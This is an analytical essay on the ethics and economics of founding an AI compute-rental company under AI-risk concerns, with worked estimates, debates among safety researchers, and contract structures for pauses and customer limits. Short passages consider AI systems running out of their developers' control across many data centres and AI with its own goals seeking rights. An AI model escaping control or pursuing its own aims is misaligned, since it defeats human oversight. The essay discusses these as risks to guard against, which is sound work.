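Rules that bind every provider would prevent this, but they would also reduce the difference a safety-minded owner makes. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed reporting requirement. The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on developers instead. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable models to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A developer that has to meet this standard will demand good security from any supplier, even one whose owner cares little about safety.

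Chipmakers can impose checks too. Nvidia plans to make rental firms outside the United States verify where their chips are, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), but has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The method could reveal that chips had been smuggled abroad, but not how they were being used.

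A good owner may differ most from a bad one on security. A frontier model is a set of files that a thief could copy, and the data centre's owner controls who enters the building, repairs the servers and can reach the network. Some smaller rental firms reportedly lack even basic security certificates.

Suppose a careless rival would have a 2% chance of letting someone steal a frontier model during the contract, and the founder's firm would have a 1% chance. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a thief would gain roughly 120 days. The founder's extra care would prevent 1.2 days of that gain on average, which is comparable to the speed-up from supplying the compute. The two aren't equivalent, because a stolen model spreads dangerous abilities without advancing the frontier. Both percentages are invented, and the founder would make less difference to security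 if the developer sent its own guards and engineers to every site.

An owner might even make money from this. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helped the internet economy grow. He runs a fund that invests in safety start-ups, including one that proves where AI computation takes place. His argument is about companies that sell safety as a product, and it applies to a firm that rents out compute only to the extent that customers will pay more for a well-guarded cluster. A developer has good reason to pay for protection against theft, but much less reason to pay a supplier to look for faults in the developer's own conduct. Ralston also doubts that profit alone will deal with misaligned systems.

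### Is the owner free to refuse?

The most dramatic benefit an owner could offer is to switch off the chips in an emergency. This is technically easy because the firm controls the power and the network. But the owner would probably learn of the danger from the developer, which can stop the job itself. The owner's ability to shut down the chips matters if the developer refuses to act or has lost control of the system, but only if enough of that system is running at the owner's site. If a model had copies in a dozen data centres, shutting down one site would leave the other copies running.

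Cutting off a customer to slow it down would achieve even less. If Volta withdrew Tydal at the end of 2027, the customer would lose about 1.4% of its compute and could start looking for a replacement the same day.

Volta would suffer far more. At the contract's average rate, each month without payment would cost it about $139 million, nearly half of the $300 million it had raised from investors by August. It would still owe Bitdeer rent. Rental firms lack the cash flow of the big technology companies, as IO Fund's investor newsletter *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* notes, so few could survive a long stoppage.

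Lenders can also influence whom the firm supplies, because the customer's promise to pay often secures the loan. In November 2026, CoreWeave was reportedly seeking a $4.3 billion loan secured by its contract with Meta (Voltgrid News, *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract*, 2026). If it got the loan and then cut Meta off over a safety concern, it would lose the income its lenders were relying on. They could then try to take over the chips and find an operator who would keep supplying Meta.

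A founder has the most freedom to set terms before signing the contract. It could allow the firm to suspend service if a government orders a pause, or if the developer breaks its own published safety policy. Lenders would probably charge more interest for the added risk. If they charged 9% instead of 8% on a five-year loan of $5 billion, the yearly repayments would rise by about $33 million, or 2% of what Volta's contract brings in each year. A developer desperate for capacity might accept a price 2% higher, but one with several similar offers would probably choose a supplier without the clause.

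Developers might more readily accept a clause for an agreed pause, because their fixed commitments make any pause expensive. A supplier could offer to postpone the payments and add the lost months to the end of the contract. Volta has time to do this because its lease at Tydal lasts ten years longer than its customer's contract. But during a one-year pause it would still owe about $290 million in rent and, if it had $5 billion of debt at 8%, another $400 million in interest, so it would need a large reserve or a lender willing to wait.

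This clause would help the customer as well as the public, and developers could ask all their suppliers for it. One firm's clause would cover only a small part of a developer's commitments, but other suppliers and their lenders could copy it.

A firm with many small customers loses little revenue by refusing one of them, and a firm that doesn't depend on lenders can afford to refuse even a large one. Voltage Park could buy its first chips without borrowing because the Navigation Fund's $900 million exceeded their price. The fund, then the company's only owner, was a charity that could accept lower returns. Few founders will have as much freedom to choose their customers. Since the merger, the fund can choose the company's customers only if its shares carry enough votes or the other owners agree.

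## How should a founder who worries about AI risk decide?

Two founders can agree on how much a compute company would speed up AI development, how likely a rival would be to step in, and how valuable the donations would be, and still make opposite decisions because they follow different rules.

### What each rule asks

A founder who maximises expected value multiplies the good or harm in each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. This rule takes full account of replaceability and allows a large enough donation to outweigh any harm. It also depends on numbers that nobody has measured, so a founder who wants to start the firm can usually find estimates that make it the best option.

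A stricter rule is to avoid work that does serious harm, even for good ends. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, treats this as a default with rare exceptions. The hard part is deciding which work is harmful. 80,000 Hours has advertised safety-research jobs at frontier developers and defended this against critics who think those jobs do more harm than good, so it evidently considers the role as well as the employer. A compute supplier would find it harder to separate its role from the customer's main business, because that business runs on the supplier's compute.

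Founders can also defer to other people's judgement. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten well-meaning people could each take a step that is in fact harmful, and each independently has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. If any of them can act alone, there is an 89% chance that somebody will. If they act only when at least six of the ten agree, the chance falls to 0.6%. A founder following this reasoning would act only if informed peers who share the founder's aims would agree, which excludes a bank, because its aim is different.

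This reasoning fits compute only in part, because one founder's restraint rarely decides whether an industry with so many firms grows. Restraint matters more when the founder has something few others have, such as an unused site with power or a new way to borrow. The unilateralist's curse also gives founders a reason to suspect their own reasoning if most worried people with the right skills have considered this business and stayed out.

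Maximising expected value requires comparing the firm with the founder's best alternative, but people often compare it with doing nothing. The alternatives can be quite good. For example, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. A founder who prefers business could sell safeguards, which Ralston considers a large opportunity across many industries.

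An early investor in Anthropic has suggested that one reason to prefer AI businesses as a source of donations is that their investors get richer when AI moves fast, which is also when safety work most needs the money. But a founder can get the same benefit by buying listed shares in CoreWeave or Nvidia from another investor, which adds almost no compute.

### What is a day worth?

Commenters debated the expected-value rule under a post, since retracted by its author, that urged people to launch AI start-ups and spend the proceeds on safety. The author guessed that a start-up worth $10 billion would bring advanced AI forward by a few weeks at most, and evidently thought $10 billion was worth three weeks. One critic would perhaps have accepted advanced AI a day sooner for $10 billion, but not two days sooner for $20 billion, because some research has to happen in sequence and more money can't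 replace the time it takes. The critic also thought that safety work had enough money but too few talented people and too little time.

The author's trade implies that a day is worth about $476 million, and the critic's implies $10 billion. The earlier estimate of what a founder would have to donate to make up for Volta's speed-up comes to about $11 million a day, roughly 1/900 of the critic's figure.

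In the earlier example, founding Volta let the founder donate $140 million more than another business would have. With a speed-up of 0.4 days, the extra donations outweigh the harm if each day of speed-up does less than $350 million of harm. So the founder passes the test at the lowest of the three prices per day and fails it at the other two.

The prices look less arbitrary when read as claims about what donations achieve. If a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, as in the earlier illustration, the critic's price implies that $10 billion in grants would cut it by about 1 in 36,500, and the author's price implies about 1 in 1,700. A price of $11 million a day implies a cut of about 2.5 percentage points, which seems implausibly large. But the first $100 million probably achieves more per dollar than $10 billion would, so the right price for one founder may be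 well below the critic's.

The critic also objected that a company that earns its founder a fortune has probably had an unusually large effect on AI, which applies strongly to compute. A founder can easily make the mistake of counting the profits of a successful company but the harm of a small one. Volta's investors presumably valued it at $2.4 billion because they expect it to build more than one site. If that value depends on four sites like Tydal, the founder should weigh the donation against 1.6 days instead of 0.4, and the break-even price falls to about $88 million a day.

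The critic also expected funders and staff to push a profitable start-up towards building advanced AI itself. A firm that rents out compute is less likely to build it, but its investors may push the firm to serve frontier AI developers.

### Which start-ups do worried people object to?

These debates weren't about compute suppliers specifically, so their standards have to be adapted somewhat. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, by someone at the safety group Coordinal Research, describes getting opposite advice from different people, and sometimes from the same person a month later. Coordinal was moving towards becoming a non-profit but hadn't ruled out becoming a company.

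Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that almost all start-ups are good for the world, and that the exceptions mostly make a concentrated bet on creating very powerful AI or speeding up AI research. He warned that people who worry about AI are especially likely to found such companies, because their unusual belief that powerful AI is coming gives them an advantage over other investors in that area. The warning applies well to compute, because someone who expected the AI boom early could have made a lot of money from data centres.

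Another commenter first claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then limited the claim to general-purpose frontier developers. The commenter thought narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up advanced AI were probably fine. By this standard, and by Habryka's, a site for a frontier developer looks worse than a marketplace with many kinds of customers.

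Founders' attitude to risk matters too. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by Ryan Kidd, argues that the field should give more status to people who start organisations. Kidd, himself a founder, admits a conflict of interest. One commenter pointed out that the obvious examples are the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by Mechanize. Another argued that founders in this field should be cautious. Investors like bold founders because an investor can lose only the money they put in, while a few big successes pay for many failures. The harm that an AI company does to everyone else has no such limit. One reply was that a start-up can hardly do much harm when the rest of the economy is already working so hard to advance AI. This reply repeats the replaceability argument and has the same weakness if many founders rely on it.

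Mechanize had provoked a fiercer argument in April 2025, when Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch AI to start it. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise ordinary jobs, and hoped to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. Defenders said the founders were acting on views they had held openly for some time. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AI systems with goals of their own to seek legal rights and trade with people rather than overthrow governments, so even those systems might leave people better off. A critic replied that sincere beliefs don't make an act less harmful. The critic is right, but sincerity still affects how far to trust the founders with later decisions.

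Part of the quarrel was about money Epoch AI had raised from donors who cared about AI safety. One commenter thought the real complaint was that Mechanize was allegedly using work those donors had funded to do the opposite of what they wanted. Others doubted that Epoch AI had ever promised to put safety first. A compute founder could avoid this complaint by not taking safety donors' money for a research cluster that might later serve frontier developers.

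Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch AI, also drew criticism for writing that he would refuse to wait 100 years even if waiting cut the risk of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then. His critics called this selfish. But waiting would reduce the risk by only 0.14 percentage points per year, well below the 0.76-point break-even for people alive today, so someone who counted every living person equally but didn't count future generations could also refuse.

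casebash, in *casebash's Shortform*, drew a lesson about hiring from the affair: a job gives someone power that outlasts the job, so an employer should consider whom it wants to empower. For a compute founder, this applies to investors and co-founders at least as much as to staff, since they may control the chips later.

### Does Bengio's call extend to suppliers?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asks researchers at those companies to consider whether they want to be part of a dangerous race. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he accepts that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to release.

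Bengio was writing to researchers, so applying his call to suppliers goes beyond what he wrote, but in one way it applies more strongly to them. The best reason to stay at a developer is the chance to influence it from inside, and a supplier has less influence over it and sees less of what it does. Bengio also rejects the argument that a company must race because a rival or China would otherwise get there first. A founder who says rival suppliers would otherwise provide the compute is making a similar argument.

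In another way, Bengio's call applies less to founders. A researcher who leaves takes scarce expertise out of the race and may bring it to safety work, which Bengio says lacks people and time. If a founder turns down a contract, the developer can offer it to someone else. But founders can still take their skills to safety work. Bengio's non-profit LawZero, which aims to build AI that is safe by design, recently received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and hopes to secure billions more. An organisation with that budget will presumably need a lot of compute, and a founder who can find sites and arrange financing could help supply it.

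Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would rule out even a 1 in 90,000 increase from Volta, but it would also rule out many ordinary uses of chips that slightly advance AI. His account of his own career is more useful to a founder. He kept dismissing warnings about AI because he loved the work and didn't want to believe it could do harm. A founder with a large stake in a compute firm has the same temptation to dismiss warnings, and a financial reason to do so.

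Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't by itself determine whether a founder should start a compute company. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, but was still working there.

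### A compute founder who writes about AI risk

Jake Cannell co-founded Vast.ai, a marketplace set up in 2018 where owners of AI chips rent them out. On LessWrong, where his posts are collected in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, he describes himself as having a compute-market start-up and working towards aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people want it to.

To the extent that Cannell worries about AI risk, he mostly expects a gradual loss of control and finds a sudden takeover less likely. He expects people to depend on AI for every important decision, and AI to run most of the economy within a few decades while biological humans fall behind. He thinks AI minds will resemble ours because developers train them on human thoughts, but he warns that a perfectly human AI could still be extremely dangerous. He also hopes that advanced technology will defeat death by letting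 minds exist outside biological bodies, and Vast.ai's official vision is similar.

Someone with these beliefs has more to gain from early AI than a founder who expects it to kill everyone. But another of Cannell's arguments supports caution. He thinks aligned and unaligned systems would take much the same first steps, so people might not be able to tell them apart. He therefore thinks it is important to have an alignment method that works at large scale before scaling up, but cheap compute makes it easier to scale up without one.

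Cannell's writing shows that a view about AI risk includes how likely disaster is, how suddenly it would come and how much good AI could do. Each of these can change what a founder should decide. None of it is an argument for founding Vast.ai, and he wrote at least some of it years after he started the company, so it can't show why he did.

### Three firms under each rule

The table estimates the speed-up from three possible firms. The first is Volta's 121-megawatt site at Tydal. The second is a marketplace that finds users for the equivalent of 10 idle megawatts, about 9 of which are a net addition in the first months. The third is a 10-megawatt cluster reserved for safety and academic research. The figures for any firm that turns frontier developers away are based on the assumptions that 60% of its users would otherwise have rented elsewhere and that frontier developers take 30% of the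 capacity those users leave free.

| Firm | Speed-up | Cost if a day is worth $11 million | $476 million | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site for a frontier developer | 0.4 days | $4.4 million | $190 million | $4 billion |
| Marketplace, if frontier developers buy all the hours | 0.32 days | $3.5 million | $152 million | $3.2 billion |
| Marketplace that excludes frontier developers | 0.06 days | $0.7 million | $29 million | $600 million |
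| Research cluster | 0.04 days' delay to 0.06 days' speed-up | at most $0.7 million | at most $29 million | at most $600 million |

The open marketplace has a twelfth of Tydal's megawatts but almost the same effect, because its computing hours would otherwise go unused, while most of Tydal's chips would otherwise run elsewhere. A small firm therefore isn't automatically a safer choice.

The site's founder can't get much help from an expected value calculation, because the result depends on the value assigned to a day and the range is too wide. The rule against serious harm gives a clearer answer. A founder who thinks the customer is endangering everyone would be supplying it knowingly and freely, under a long contract that is hard to leave, which would break the rule.

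Informed peers would probably object as well. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Signing it doesn't show that they oppose data centres, and people who want a coordinated slowdown may see no point in one supplier's refusal. In a survey, about 70% of alignment researchers disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance AI's abilities. But that question was about research that directly helps safety, unlike a commercial lease. The founder also has good alternatives, and could use the same skills to build power lines or a cluster for a non-profit.

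The marketplace founder has more leeway. Supplying general-purpose computing isn't seriously harmful in itself, though renting thousands of chips to anyone who pays, without asking who they are, comes closer. Peers who accept ordinary AI start-ups would probably accept a marketplace that serves them. A service that pools chips from many separate owners is badly suited to the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips on one fast network, but a marketplace for whole clusters can attract frontier developers. Excluding those developers would cut the cost in the table by about four-fifths. If the business can't survive without them, the founder should judge it as a supplier to frontier developers.

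The research cluster would do little harm, and peers would probably approve of its purpose. The case for building it is weaker when compared with the alternatives, because renting is usually enough except for research on very large models. At the price in Nscale's contract, 10 megawatts would cost about $160 million a year, most of which could pay researchers instead. If the founder builds the cluster anyway, its expected value depends almost entirely on what the researchers discover, because its effect on timelines is tiny either way.

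### What to commit to before taking investment

Once outside investors own part of the firm, each new limit on customers costs the investors money, and they can refuse it. Good intentions also fade once people's jobs depend on the business. A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* observed that it can be very hard to stop an activity once people earn their living from it, especially if outsiders can't easily judge its value.

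Anthropic once pledged to halt development of its models if it couldn't control the risks, but The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that it has since removed the pledge. A company that can rewrite its own promises may do so when keeping them becomes expensive, so a founder should give someone outside the firm the right to enforce each commitment.

The table gives the usual position, though the details vary by country and contract. In the United States, for example, a bankrupt company can often drop contracts that still require work from both sides, and a court can sell its assets free of most other claims.

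| Commitment | After a sale | After a default |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy on which customers to refuse | New owners can drop it | Lenders or a new operator can ignore it |
| Customer limits in the site's lease | Bind a buyer who keeps the lease | Bind a new operator who takes over the lease, unless the landlord agrees to drop them |
| A trust's veto over new customers | Survives if a buyer takes the company, but not if it buys only the chips | Usually ends when lenders sell the chips |
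| Founder's shares, given to a safety charity | The charity gets its part of the price | Usually worthless |
| A share of revenue, paid monthly to a safety charity | Continues if the buyer takes on the contract | Stops, though the charity can usually keep earlier payments |
| Pause clause in the customer's contract | Passes to the buyer with the contract | Survives if the new operator keeps the contract |

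Customer limits should cover resale, or a permitted customer could pass the compute on to a frontier developer. They should also use a measurable threshold, such as the total compute a customer uses for training across all its suppliers, because "frontier developer" will mean something different in three years. The supplier can't see that total, so the customer would have to report it and let an auditor check it.

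A veto protects the public only if its holder is willing to use it. The Navigation Fund owned all of Voltage Park and still let it merge into a company that seeks frontier AI developers as customers. A founder could instead give the veto to trustees with a written duty to consider AI risk and no financial stake in the firm.

Monthly donations have an advantage over donated shares because they start before the firm makes a profit. One per cent of Volta's contract revenue would be about $17 million a year, or $100 million over six years, and the charity would have most of it even if the firm failed near the end. Lenders will want their own payments to come first, so the founder has to settle this with them before they lend.

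A cap on profits can backfire. In the debate over net-positive start-ups, one commenter pointed out that if investors can earn at most 100 times their money, they will prefer plans that could return far more, since those plans are the most likely to reach the cap. The commenter suggested selling someone the right to buy the company for $1 billion. The buyer would get any value above that, so the founder and investors would gain nothing from further growth. For a compute firm, who the buyer is matters a lot, because whoever uses the option also gets the chips. A hyperscaler would be a poor choice, and a safety charity would be a better one if it could raise the $1 billion.

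Stopping conditions need a trigger that the firm doesn't control. An independent evaluator such as METR could decide whether a customer has broken its own safety policy. Unless the firm has a cash reserve or patient lenders, a long pause would probably end in default. The lenders would then decide what happened to the chips. The next operator would be bound only by limits that the lenders had accepted in the loan agreement or that came with the site.
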